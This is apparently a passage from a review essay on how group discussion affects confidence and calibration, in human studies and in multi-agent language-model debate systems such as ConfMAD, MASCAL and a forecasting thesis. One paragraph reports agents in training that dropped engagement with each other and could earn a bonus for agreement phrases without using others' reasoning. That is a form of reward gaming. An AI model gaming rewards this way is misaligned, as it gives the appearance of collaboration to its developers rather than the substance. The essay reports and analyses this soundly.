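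A third process is repetition, which can make opinions more extreme without new arguments or approval from others. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who stated their view more often became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments.

The supply of arguments also helps explain why some discussions don't polarize. The political scientist James Fishkin gathers people with varied views and gives them briefing materials on each issue. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) notes that these groups don't polarize systematically. He attributes this partly to the briefing materials, since in the usual experiments all the arguments come from the participants. In one of Fishkin's deliberations, Republican support for forcing undocumented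 immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 percent (Colorado Politics, 2026).

### When moving past the average is justified

If the argument theory is even partly right, polarization isn't necessarily a mistake. Two agents with independent evidence should end up more confident than either was alone, and so should people with different arguments.

Suppose three engineers inspect a bridge. Before the inspection, they think it's equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each finds two warning signs and one reassuring sign. Every warning sign doubles the odds that the bridge is unsafe, every reassuring sign halves them, and all the signs are independent. Each engineer ends up with odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent, that the bridge is unsafe. What they should believe after talking depends on what they found and what they mention:

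| What the engineers found and shared | Confidence after discussion that the bridge is unsafe |
|---|---|
| All found the same three signs | 67% |
| All found different signs and share everything | 89% |
| All found different signs but mention only the warnings | 97% |

In the second case the group has six warnings and three reassuring signs, so the odds are 8 to 1, or 89 percent. All three engineers should move well past their average, and past the most worried of them. In the third case each engineer knows all six warnings but only one reassuring sign. An engineer who assumes the others had nothing reassuring to report would put the odds at 32 to 1, or 97 percent, and the extra eight points are inflation. Moving to 89 percent in the first case would also be inflation, because the engineers would be counting the same signs three times.

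An observer who saw only the engineers' confidence before and after couldn't tell these cases apart. All three start from 67 percent and unanimous agreement. The Colorado experiment has the same limitation, because its participants may have learned something relevant or may only have heard one side.

*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (2024) uses a formal model to compare how often a majority vote is right before and after members share evidence. Voting without discussion has three weaknesses. A fact that everyone knows influences every vote, so it counts too much. A member with a lot of evidence has no more say than one with very little. And different people may hold facts that are informative only in combination. Discussion usually reduces all three weaknesses, but the paper identifies four exceptions in which it makes the majority less reliable, always by making the first weakness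 worse. For example, discussion can spread a misleading report from one member to the whole group, so that it sways every vote instead of one.

The model assumes that people share what they know. In practice, they often discuss what everyone already knew. Hidden-profile experiments study this tendency.

### What happens to confidence

On questions with known answers, discussion often makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In the three studies in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people talked with others and then made the final decision alone. When they predicted the results of sports matches, talking raised their confidence but didn't improve their accuracy, their calibration, or how well their confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones.

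Heath and Gonzalez also used dilemmas like Stoner's, in which some participants met only people who disagreed with them. Many of these participants neither switched nor became less sure, which is hard to explain if people treat discussion as a way to collect information. Heath and Gonzalez propose that having to explain a choice to others makes people more confident in it. Brauer and colleagues' finding on repeated statements is consistent with this.

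Not every group becomes more overconfident, however. Sniezek and Henry (1989) asked people, alone and in groups of three, to estimate how often each of 15 causes of death occurs in the United States. For each cause, they also gave a range they were 99 percent sure contained the true figure. Groups gave more accurate estimates than individuals, but also narrower ranges. According to Collins, in *Group deliberation*, the greater accuracy roughly offset the narrower ranges, so groups were about as overconfident in their ranges as individuals. But 98 percent of participants thought their group's judgments were in the top half for accuracy.

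Extra confidence can also make a group worse at using advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes a study by Julia Minson in which people made estimates alone or in pairs, saw other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. Working together made people more confident and less willing to use the outside estimates. The pairs' first estimates were more accurate than those of individuals, but that advantage disappeared after the revisions. The pairs would have done significantly better if they had given more weight to the outside estimates.

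Confidence can be useful when people use it to decide whom to follow. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a slightly stronger target. When the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task beat their better member, while very unequal pairs did worse than the better member alone. The researchers explained both results with a model in which each person communicates how sure they are and the pair goes with the surer one. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to the difference between the displays, the pair's sensitivity is

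(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

Two equally sensitive people do 1.41 times as well together as either does alone. But if one is only 30 percent as sensitive as the other, the pair does 0.92 times as well as the better member alone. The pair matches its better member when the weaker one is about 41 percent as sensitive. Below that, the weaker member's confidence gets too much weight, because confidence is a less reliable sign of being right when it comes from someone who sees poorly.

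Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained the same benefit without discussion. He paired people who had answered separately and took the more confident person's answer. The method worked because most people were right on most questions, and people are more confident in answers that most others would also give. On questions that most people got wrong, the more confident person was more likely to give the common wrong answer, and the method did worse than the better individual.

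When Koriat (2015) then let pairs talk, discussion strengthened the pattern on both a visual task and a general-knowledge test. Pairs did even better than the confidence rule on questions that most people get right, and even worse on those that most people get wrong. An average over all the questions could therefore show a benefit or a harm, depending on how many of them most people get wrong.

### Seeing numbers and hearing reasons

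People can influence each other without exchanging arguments. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 participants factual questions and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw nothing. Participants who saw either became more confident as their estimates converged, but the collective estimate didn't improve.

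Individual errors can shrink this way without the group learning anything, as with the two agents who split the difference in the previous section. An outsider who uses the spread of answers to measure uncertainty now sees a narrow range that may not contain the truth.

Discussion tends to improve estimates more than exchanging numbers does. Minson and colleagues (2011) had pairs agree on estimates either by talking or by swapping numerical bids. Both methods produced more accurate estimates than individuals made alone, but talking helped more. It also helped more when members asked how their partner had reached an estimate than when they explained their own, which fits the idea that explaining mostly strengthens the speaker's confidence. In one study, long-term dance partners estimated their own performance scores. Both partners tended to guess too high, and working together didn't make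 them more accurate.

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) likewise found that discussion brought people's estimates closer together and made them more accurate. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford reports an experiment with a live audience in which groups of five discussed each question for about a minute. The average of four groups' answers was better than the average of 1,400 individual ones. But *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, which tested 324 students in groups of 3, 7 and 11, found that averages of independent estimates were somewhat more accurate than the estimates of groups that talked face to face or exchanged written feedback.

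Part of the disagreement may come from who is confident at the start. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Wise teamwork*, studied 969 face-to-face discussions in which teams estimated quantities such as distances and dates. Participants nearly always expected discussion to help, but it made some estimates better and others worse than the average of the team's first answers. Discussion was more likely to help when the more accurate members had been more confident beforehand. *Wise teamwork* calls this collective calibration, although it is closer to discrimination because it depends on members' relative confidence. The researchers attribute the result to groups listening to their most confident members, which helps only if those members know more.

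The best evidence that discussion can improve confidence judgments comes from forecasting teams. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that working in teams improved both calibration and resolution in the forecasting tournaments that Satopää and colleagues later analysed with the BIN model. Unlike most laboratory groups, these teams worked on real events for months and learned how their earlier forecasts had turned out.

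### Structured elicitation

Some researchers have tried to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting the pressure to agree. The oldest such method is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give anonymous estimates, a coordinator sends back a summary (in many versions with reasons), and the experts revise. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the average or median. In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, Delphi did better than a plain average of independent estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and the same in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and the same in two.

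Delphi's record looks surprising next to Lorenz and colleagues' result, since their experiment resembled Delphi except that participants didn't see each other's reasons. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the mean, the mean doesn't change. Delphi can improve the mean only if the people who are more wrong move further, which is plausible for experts who read each other's reasons but less plausible for people who see only numbers.

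Hanea and colleagues (2017) describe a newer method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research the question and answer privately. They then see each other's anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who makes sure that everyone understands the question the same way and that the group considers evidence on both sides. The experts don't have to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these second estimates. Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the method with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were nearly always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved judgments further. Dezecache and colleagues (2022) also found that small groups that deliberated predicted future events better than individuals or larger crowds that didn't.

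### What to expect from language models

Discussion in human groups usually risks inflating confidence rather than lowering it. If language models behave like people, a panel that starts out in agreement should become more confident, whether its answer is right or wrong. The problem should be worst for copies of one model, which are likely to share mistakes as the dance partners did. Asking agents to restate their reasons every round may make the problem worse.

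Members of panels that start out divided should instead move toward each other, which in forecasting often means toward 50 percent. This fall in confidence can be entirely justified. A study that reports one average for all its questions may therefore mix a justified fall where agents initially disagreed with an unjustified rise where they agreed, so it should report the two kinds of question separately.

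The human results also suggest that discussion will improve discrimination mainly when agents have different information, or when the agents that are right start out more confident. The Qwen and Ministral teams in *The Cost of Consensus* often didn't meet the second condition, because their members tended to state identical confidence.

The human pattern may not carry over completely to language models. Many models start so close to 100 percent that their confidence has little room to rise. Models often write out their reasons before giving their first answer, so any boost from explaining may already be part of their starting confidence. It also isn't clear that models in a panel have anything like the desire for a group's approval. But if agents that agree with each other all become less confident after talking, findings from psychology don't readily explain the drop, and the cause is more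 likely to be the models or their instructions.

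## Systems built to calibrate confidence through discussion

*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Collaborative Calibration, an early attempt to calibrate language models by having them talk to each other. The *Wise teamwork* experiments on human groups helped inspire it. Other researchers have since adapted its design or found different ways to bring confidence into a debate. Most of these systems combine discussion with something else, such as a correction fitted on past answers or extra training for the agents, so a good final score doesn't show that the discussion helped.

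### Collaborative Calibration

Collaborative Calibration needs no training. Specialised agents first answer the question, and general agents then argue about the answers:

1. Six specialised agents answer alone, each with a confidence. They run on GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and a Cohere model, and their prompts tell them to reason step by step, write a program, search the web or recall background knowledge.
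2. GPT-3.5 groups answers that mean the same thing. Each group is a stance, with a number of supporters and an average confidence.
3. Six general agents, all GPT-3.5, each receive a stance to defend. Popular stances get more defenders. The agents write arguments and rate each other's, and a search tool checks doubtful claims.
4. Each agent reads one argument for its stance and one against, with their ratings and the number of agents on each side. It then votes again and explains whether its confidence should change.
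5. In a separate request, each agent states a new confidence. The majority answer wins, and its supporters' average confidence becomes the group's.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions from each of five tasks and on a smaller set about business ethics. The most useful comparison is with six independent GPT-3.5 answers, combined using both their agreement and their stated confidence:

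| Task | ECE, independent | ECE, discussion | Brier, independent | Brier, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 |
| Date Understanding | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| TriviaQA | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

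ECE was lower with discussion on five of the six tasks, but the Brier score was lower on only two. On SciQ and AmbigQA, ECE fell while the Brier score rose by about 0.03. If discussion had only pulled confidence in the same answers toward a fixed value, a fall in ECE would normally have come with a fall in the Brier score. Either the group was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, or it answered less accurately. Yang and colleagues report neither AUROC nor accuracy for these comparisons, so we can't tell which.

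Much of the large improvement on GSM8K, however, probably came from better answers. An overconfident system can have an average gap of 66 points between confidence and accuracy only if at least 66 percent of its answers are wrong. Most of the independent answers must therefore have been wrong, while the agents in Collaborative Calibration could write programs to do the arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues compared confidence before and after discussion only on TriviaQA, where they report that ECE and the Brier score both fell significantly. But TriviaQA is also the only task where the full system did worse than six independent answers on both scores. The discussion seems to have partly corrected a problem that the first stage created.

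The agents may also have relied on the vote count more than on the arguments. In one sample explanation, an agent keeps its confidence because the others unanimously agree with it. Counting independent votes would give the same information without a discussion. Elahi and colleagues note that recent work often attributes the gains from debate to this kind of aggregation. Testing this would have required some agents that saw only the vote count and others that reconsidered alone. The study also has no matched recalibration. The method needs no training, but it does require fitting, because it uses questions with known answers to decide which kinds of specialised agent get more places.

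### The same design for questions about images

*Refine and Align* (Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues, 2025) adapts this design to questions about images in a system called AlignVQA. Four small open models, each with its own style of prompt, answer first. Copies of one of them, Phi-4-multimodal, then debate the answers. The system calculates confidence from token probabilities, and the added text of a debate can by itself change those probabilities.

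Pandey and colleagues also trained the first-stage models with a new loss, AlignCal. If p_max is the highest probability the model gives to any option and p_y is the probability it gives to the right one, the loss is

p_y(1 − p_max) + (1 − p_y)p_max.

The loss approximates the average gap between the model's confidence and its correctness, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it is high when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers add it to focal loss, a standard training loss that gives less weight to examples the model already answers well.

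That distance is an odd target for calibration. If answers of a certain kind are right 60 percent of the time, a confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but has an average distance of 0.48, while a confidence of 1 has an average distance of 0.40. On its own, AlignCal would therefore push the model toward certainty on such answers, so any benefit depends on focal loss counteracting this.

The researchers tested the system on multiple-choice science questions from ScienceQA and yes-or-no questions about medical scans from VQA-RAD. The single model in the table is Gemma 3 4B.

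| System | ECE on ScienceQA | ECE on VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma, no debate | 0.396 | 0.375 |
| Untrained agents after debate | 0.270 | 0.146 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.268 | 0.117 |
| The same, with Dirichlet calibration | not possible | 0.041 |
| Gemma trained with AlignCal and focal loss, no debate | 0.058 | 0.137 |
| Agents trained with both losses, after debate | 0.055 | 0.098 |

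On ScienceQA, nearly all the improvement came from training, since debate lowered the trained model's ECE only from 0.058 to 0.055. Debate appears to have helped more on VQA-RAD. But Dirichlet calibration, a correction fitted on held-out answers, lowered the untrained group's ECE to 0.041, below the trained group's 0.098.

Gemma is also a weak baseline on VQA-RAD. Phi-4-multimodal, which argues in the debate, had an ECE of 0.134 on its own, slightly lower than the untrained debate's 0.146. The most accurate single model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got 69.0 percent of the questions right, compared with 65.7 percent for the debate. On ScienceQA, however, the debate had a lower ECE than any of its four models, the best of which scored 0.302.

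Calibration worsened when Pandey and colleagues added rounds of debate, with ECE rising from 0.146 to 0.188. In another test, the best single agent had an ECE of 0.100, while groups of two and three had 0.093 and 0.096, so grouping agents improved calibration very little. The study doesn't compare the debate with an average of the four models' independent answers. It also reports neither Brier scores nor AUROC, so the lower ECE could come from a general drop in confidence.

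### Correcting confidence before agents share it

Confidence can also affect how a debate runs. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that use confidence to decide which arguments to admit or to send each question to the cheapest agent that is confident enough. ConfMAD, the system in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, corrects each agent's confidence before the other agent sees it.

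ConfMAD's main experiments pair GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Both agents answer alone and then take turns for two more rounds. Each message contains reasons, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt tells the agents to pay special attention to the confidence scores. At the end, the system chooses the more confident agent's answer.

The researchers fitted the corrections on separate questions with known answers, between 200 and 1,000 for each benchmark. They took confidence either from token probabilities or from a stated number. One correction, Platt scaling, turns a raw score s into the probability

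1 / (1 + e^(−(As + B))),

with A and B fitted separately for each model. Another, histogram binning, sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin.

On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, Platt scaling raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 from 0.801 to 0.835 when confidence was measured by token probabilities. A debate without confidence scores reached 0.805, so the unscaled scores did not help. When the models stated their confidence, Platt scaling raised accuracy only from 0.829 to 0.834. Across four benchmarks, two pairs of models and both kinds of confidence, it improved accuracy in 12 of 16 cases and lowered it in three.

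Recalibration can improve accuracy in ConfMAD because each model gets a different formula. Although an increasing formula can't change how one model's answers rank, using different formulas can change which of the two models looks more confident. If both agents start at 100, for instance, their past records might turn those scores into 85 and 75.

The counts of disagreements on MMLU, which cover questions where one agent was right, the other was wrong, and their scores differed, fit this explanation. In the first round, the right agent had the higher score in 263 of 394 cases with Platt scaling and in 129 of 212 without it. The smaller total without scaling suggests that many raw scores were tied. After one exchange, the right agent had the higher score in 100 of 174 cases with Platt scaling, but in only 27 of 99 without it.

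A rough estimate from these counts is that discussion probably added around three points of accuracy. Alone, the two agents were right on 76.3 and 78.2 percent of the 2,000 questions. If exactly one was right on 394 questions, both were right on about 1,348. Choosing the first-round answer with the higher corrected confidence would then give about 1,611 right answers, or 80.6 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for the debate. The paper doesn't test this rule directly, and the estimate assumes that the agents did as well in the debate's first round as they did alone.

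Discussion did little for calibration, however, and the low final ECE came from Platt scaling, a fitted correction. Before debating, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 had raw ECEs of 0.194 and 0.153 on the questions used for fitting. The final ECE on the test questions was 0.182 after a debate with raw token probabilities and 0.010 after one with Platt scaling. Results were similar on two other benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, where ECE started between 0.22 and 0.26 and was about 0.22 after debates with raw scores.

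Histogram binning sometimes made the debate less accurate. With GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, it lowered accuracy from 0.778 to 0.753 when the agents used token probabilities. It cut GPT-4o-mini's confidence scores so much that Phi-4 looked more confident even when GPT-4o-mini was right. On BIGGSM, a set of difficult arithmetic problems, it lowered the same pair's accuracy from 0.708 to 0.675 when the agents used stated confidence. The right agent had the higher confidence score in only 22 of 82 first-round disagreements, and in none of 26 after one exchange. Phi-4 alone had an accuracy of 0.760 on these problems, higher than any version of the debate.

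A misleading confidence score can do harm in two ways in ConfMAD, by influencing the other agent and by deciding the final answer. To separate these effects, the researchers could have let agents exchange raw scores and used corrected ones only for the final choice. They found that sharing corrected scores changed the agents' own answers. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini ended at 0.833, compared with 0.806 in a debate without confidence scores, and Phi-4 ended at 0.827, compared with 0.804. But this doesn't show whether agents would have gained as much from raw scores.

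### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues argue that correcting the scores isn't enough, because agents also need to learn how to respond to each other's confidence. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the stated confidence mapped to a number between 0 and 1, the confidence reward is proportional to

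z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w).

Like the Brier score, this reward is strictly proper. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time, its average reward is −0.50 when it states 0.80 and −0.64 when it states 0.95. In a second round of training, on debates, the agents also received a larger reward for answering correctly.

The researchers extended Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which discussion leaves the expected share of the right answer unchanged, to show why confidence could help. For each answer it sees, an agent now adds the stated confidence to its tally instead of one. Suppose three agents start at 50 percent on a yes-or-no question, and each states 0.8 when its answer is right and 0.4 when it's wrong. After one round, the expected share of the right answer rises to about 57 percent. The gain comes from discrimination, meaning that agents state higher confidence when they're right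 than when they're wrong. Calibration alone doesn't help. If every agent states 0.5 on every answer, confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the expected share stays at 50 percent.

The training did improve discrimination on a set of hard questions, raising AUROC from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama. ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen and from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama. Measuring agreement among repeated answers from the same model still gave a higher AUROC, about 0.85 for both models.

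The Brier score of 0.046 reported for Qwen can't be right if it describes the same answers as the reported AUROC of 0.754 and accuracy of 57.8 percent. That AUROC means that if each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the wrong answer has at least as much confidence as the right one in at least 24.6 percent of pairs. In each of those pairs, the two squared errors add up to at least 0.5. At Qwen's accuracy, the Brier score must then be at least 0.052.

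All of these scores come from the first part of training, before any debate. The paper has no ECE or AUROC for confidence at the end of a debate, so it can't show whether discussion made the trained agents' confidence better or worse.

It does show a gain in accuracy. The full method also starts each debate with a varied set of answers, by sampling ten and keeping the five that differ most. It beat a majority vote among five untrained agents on all six benchmarks with both models, by 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Llama went from 29.0 to 35.2 percent.

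Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to combine answers without the confidence reward. With the same varied starting answers, the full method did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but usually by only about one point. In another test, they had the trained agents start from the untrained agents' first answers. The trained agents corrected more mistakes and kept more right answers, so better first answers don't fully explain the gain. But the training also rewarded correct answers, and the researchers didn't test whether the trained agents would improve as much by reconsidering alone. They also didn't report a majority vote among trained agents.

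During training, the agents stopped responding to each other's reasoning or confidence and wrote only a final answer, which suggests that they didn't always need the discussion. The researchers then added a bonus for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". Agents can earn this bonus without using what the others wrote.

### Hiding the partner's confidence

In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted ConfMAD and Zhu and colleagues' method to tasks in which one agent hands its work to another, and tested both on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. When the second agent reviewed the first one's solution to a logic or mathematics problem, the AUROC of the final confidence was between 0.52 and 0.58 for both methods. An untrained pair of agents that did not share their confidence with each other reached 0.72 on logic and 0.77 on mathematics.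 Both methods did better than that pair on questions that required searching for documents.

This doesn't test debate itself, and the low scores may have more to do with how the agents expressed confidence. Fan and colleagues' own system, MASCAL, measures confidence by how strongly the model prefers a special token meaning high over one meaning low. When they had the model write its confidence as a number instead, MASCAL's AUROC on logic problems also fell to 0.52, from 0.79.

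MASCAL trains each agent to answer correctly and to give calibrated confidence. After training, the researchers hid the first agent's confidence from the second or replaced it with a random number, leaving the rest of the message unchanged. None of the earlier systems was tested with this control.

| First agent's confidence | Search: accuracy | Search: Brier score | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: Brier score |
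|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 59.0% | 0.195 | 78.7% | 0.082 |
| Hidden | 50.0% | 0.304 | 77.4% | 0.165 |
| Random | 49.3% | 0.306 | 73.1% | 0.262 |

The second agent clearly used the confidence it received. On mathematics it could check the solution itself, so hiding the confidence reduced accuracy only slightly, but the agent's own Brier score still doubled. Sharing poorly calibrated confidence could also be worse than sharing none. In a version of the search task with two first-stage agents, Fan and colleagues removed the calibration loss from the final agent's training. Accuracy fell to 51.8 percent, below the 54.8 percent of a trained system that shared no confidence.

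The effect of hiding confidence may be overstated, because the second agent always saw a confidence score in training and might do badly without one. A fairer comparison would train another pair of agents with the same calibration loss but never let them share confidence.

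## Twenty forecasting agents whose discussion acted like a pull toward 50 percent

Jerick Shi's senior thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), compared discussion with simply lowering confidence, which none of the studies in the last section did. Shi had twenty copies of a model discuss forecasting questions, then applied a formula that moves every forecast toward 50 percent. After that correction, forecasts scored about the same with or without discussion. Shi concludes that discussion adds uncertainty without improving reasoning, which is the most direct argument so far that discussion only lowers confidence.

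### The experiment

The 483 yes-or-no questions come from Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events. All opened before 2024, resolved in 2024 or 2025, and had at least 100 human forecasters. Nearly half are about politics and human affairs, and 112 are about technology.

Shi tested six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, three from Meta's Llama 3 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The models had no access to web search or news. In the baseline, a model reads the question and must answer yes or no. Its forecast is the probability it assigns to "yes" divided by the combined probability it assigns to "yes" and "no".

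In the discussion condition, twenty copies of one model talk in pairs over four rounds. Each round has six exchanges, and messages can't exceed 75 tokens. After a conversation, each agent sums up one new perspective in a sentence. Once an agent has four perspectives, each new one replaces the least relevant. The agents use these perspectives in their forecasts.

The correction is

corrected forecast = (1 − λ) × forecast + λ × 0.5.

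With λ at 0 the forecast stays as it was, and with λ at 1 every forecast becomes 50 percent. For each model, Shi looked for the λ that gave the lowest Brier score on 80 percent of the questions, once for forecasts made alone and once for forecasts made after discussion. The other 20 percent were for testing. These are the results as the paper prints them:

| Model | Brier, alone | Brier, discussion | λ, alone | λ, discussion | Corrected Brier, alone | Corrected Brier, discussion |
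|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.327 | 0.319 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.282 | 0.275 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.230 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.240 | 0.251 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.445 | 0.319 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.354 | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.239 | 0.246 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.375 | 0.342 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.223 |

Before correction, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent, which scores 0.25. Discussion lowered all six raw scores, three of them significantly. After correction, no differences were significant.

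At least one number in the table is wrong. The paper reports a 19.7 percent gain for Llama-3.1-8B, but going from 0.282 to 0.275 is a gain of only 2.5 percent. The baseline should be 0.342. The appendix gives scores of 0.342 and 0.2746, which is a gain of 19.7 percent, and its scores for separate topics average to the same two figures.

The labels for the two larger Qwen models also seem to be swapped between the main table and the appendix. In the appendix's topic scores, the 14B model goes from 0.375 to 0.342 and the 32B model from 0.354 to 0.315. If the appendix labels are right, the 32B model gained significantly from discussion, and only Llama-3.1-70B supports the paper's claim that models of 32 billion parameters or more don't benefit.

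### Why the corrected scores had to be close

A little algebra shows what the comparison can detect. For a forecast p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, let m be the average of (p − 0.5)², which measures how extreme the forecasts are. Let c be the average of (p − 0.5)(y − 0.5), which is positive if the forecasts tend to lean the right way. Then

Brier score = 0.25 + m − 2c.

The correction multiplies m by (1 − λ)² and c by (1 − λ). The best λ is therefore 1 − c/m, provided that lies between 0 and 1, and the corrected score is

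0.25 − c²/m.

If discussion only moves every forecast the same fraction of the way toward 50 percent, c²/m stays the same. But matching corrected scores don't prove this happened, because c²/m is close to zero for any forecaster that knows very little.

Setting λ to 1 turns every forecast into 0.50, which always scores 0.25. A fitted correction therefore can't do noticeably worse than 0.25, and it does noticeably better only if the forecasts contain useful information. Qwen-7B's forecasts contained almost none. At its λ of 0.97, a forecast of 0.90 becomes 0.512 and one of 0.10 becomes 0.488, so the corrected forecasts were nearly identical. Even the smallest λ in the table, 0.59, turns 0.90 into 0.664. With forecasts this weak, the corrected scores were almost bound to end up near 0.25 whatever happened in the discussion.

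The results suggest that these particular discussions added little information, but they can't show that discussion never does. The test was also small, with about 97 questions (a fifth of 483). The differences ranged from 0.011 in favour of forecasting alone for Llama-3.1-70B to 0.012 in favour of discussion for the model labelled Qwen-32B. Shi reports no AUROC or other measure of discrimination, which might have revealed a change that the corrected scores missed.

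Fifty percent is also a questionable target, because it is the best constant forecast only if half the questions resolve yes, and the paper doesn't report the share that did. If the share were 30 percent, forecasting 30 percent every time would get a Brier score of 0.21, better than anything in the table. In *Change My View?* (2026), Llama 3.1 models predicted whether someone in an online argument would be credited with changing another person's mind. Rescaling brought their Brier scores down to about 0.24, still slightly worse than the study's reference forecast.

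The formula also cannot correct a general lean toward yes. Shi's baseline prompt may encourage such a lean, because its only worked example has the answer yes. Li and colleagues pull forecasts toward 30 percent, which can correct for this.

### What λ measures

Shi treats λ as a measure of overconfidence, and by that measure, a rise after discussion means that discussion increased overconfidence. But λ depends on c as well as m. It also rises when forecasts become less informative, even if they become less extreme.

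The published figures are enough to roughly separate the two, because m equals (Brier score − 0.25) / (2λ − 1). The square root of m is a typical distance from 50 percent. For Qwen-7B, it fell from about 46 percentage points to 28, while the best corrected score stayed at 0.25. Discussion therefore only lowered the model's confidence, which accounts for the paper's largest gain, 28.3 percent.

For Llama-3.1-70B the typical distance also fell, from about 46 points to 37, although λ rose from 0.75 to 0.85. These figures imply that the forecasts became less extreme while c fell by more than half, so the model lost information faster than confidence. Shi instead describes the result as discussion amplifying overconfidence.

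A pull toward 50 percent can't explain one result by itself. On the 112 technology questions, discussion lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.284 to 0.172. Shrinkage would have helped most if every baseline forecast had been either 0 or 100 percent, with 28.4 percent of them wrong. Even then, the best λ would only have lowered the score to 0.203. The extra improvement might come from a shift toward "no", from averaging or from luck (this is the most extreme of thirty combinations of model and topic).

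### The missing average

Shi didn't compare the discussion with an average of twenty independent forecasts. The nearest thing is a table of Llama-3.1-8B's scores with different numbers of agents:

| Agents | Brier, baseline | Brier, discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3449 | 0.2967 |
| 10 | 0.3425 | 0.2816 |
| 20 | 0.3420 | 0.2746 |

The baseline hardly changes, as expected, because copies of a model that read the same prompt give "yes" nearly the same probability, so averaging them does little. After discussion, each agent has its own list of perspectives, so the forecasts can differ and averaging can help.

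Shi attributes the growing benefit to more diverse perspectives, but averaging would produce the same pattern. If n forecasts scatter independently, the score of their average follows a curve of the form a + b/n. The curve through the discussion scores for 5 and 20 agents predicts 0.2820 for 10 agents, and the actual score was 0.2816. Three points are too few to settle whether averaging is the cause, and the paper doesn't explain how it combines the agents' forecasts. Still, some or all of the improvement from adding agents could come from averaging.

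Another of Shi's experiments suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require discussion. Agents wrote four arguments about the question, read them and then forecast alone. This took Llama-3.1-8B from 0.342 to 0.288, about four-fifths of the improvement from discussion, and Qwen-7B from 0.445 to 0.336. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with arguments alone (0.313) than with discussion (0.319). Llama-3.1-70B did much worse, at 0.449. Shi takes the 8B model's additional improvement with discussion as proof that disagreement brings out new perspectives, but there is no way to tell without comparing it to the average forecast of agents who wrote arguments separately.

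The setup may also have created some of the overconfidence that discussion then reduced. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and when Shi raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B's baseline score improved from 0.366 to 0.342. This suggests that Shi read the probabilities after applying the temperature. If so, a temperature of 0.7 turned a forecast of 80 percent into 88 percent.

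### More rounds and more complex conversations

Extending the discussion from four rounds to ten brought no further improvement. The score fluctuated around 0.275, which Shi takes as more evidence that discussion only injects uncertainty. But the benefit of sharing information would also level off once every agent had heard everything. These agents also had little to share, since they were copies of one model with no outside sources. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), a market of 1,000 agents using the same model was equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. And because Shi's agents could keep only four perspectives, they couldn't have more material after ten rounds than after four rounds.

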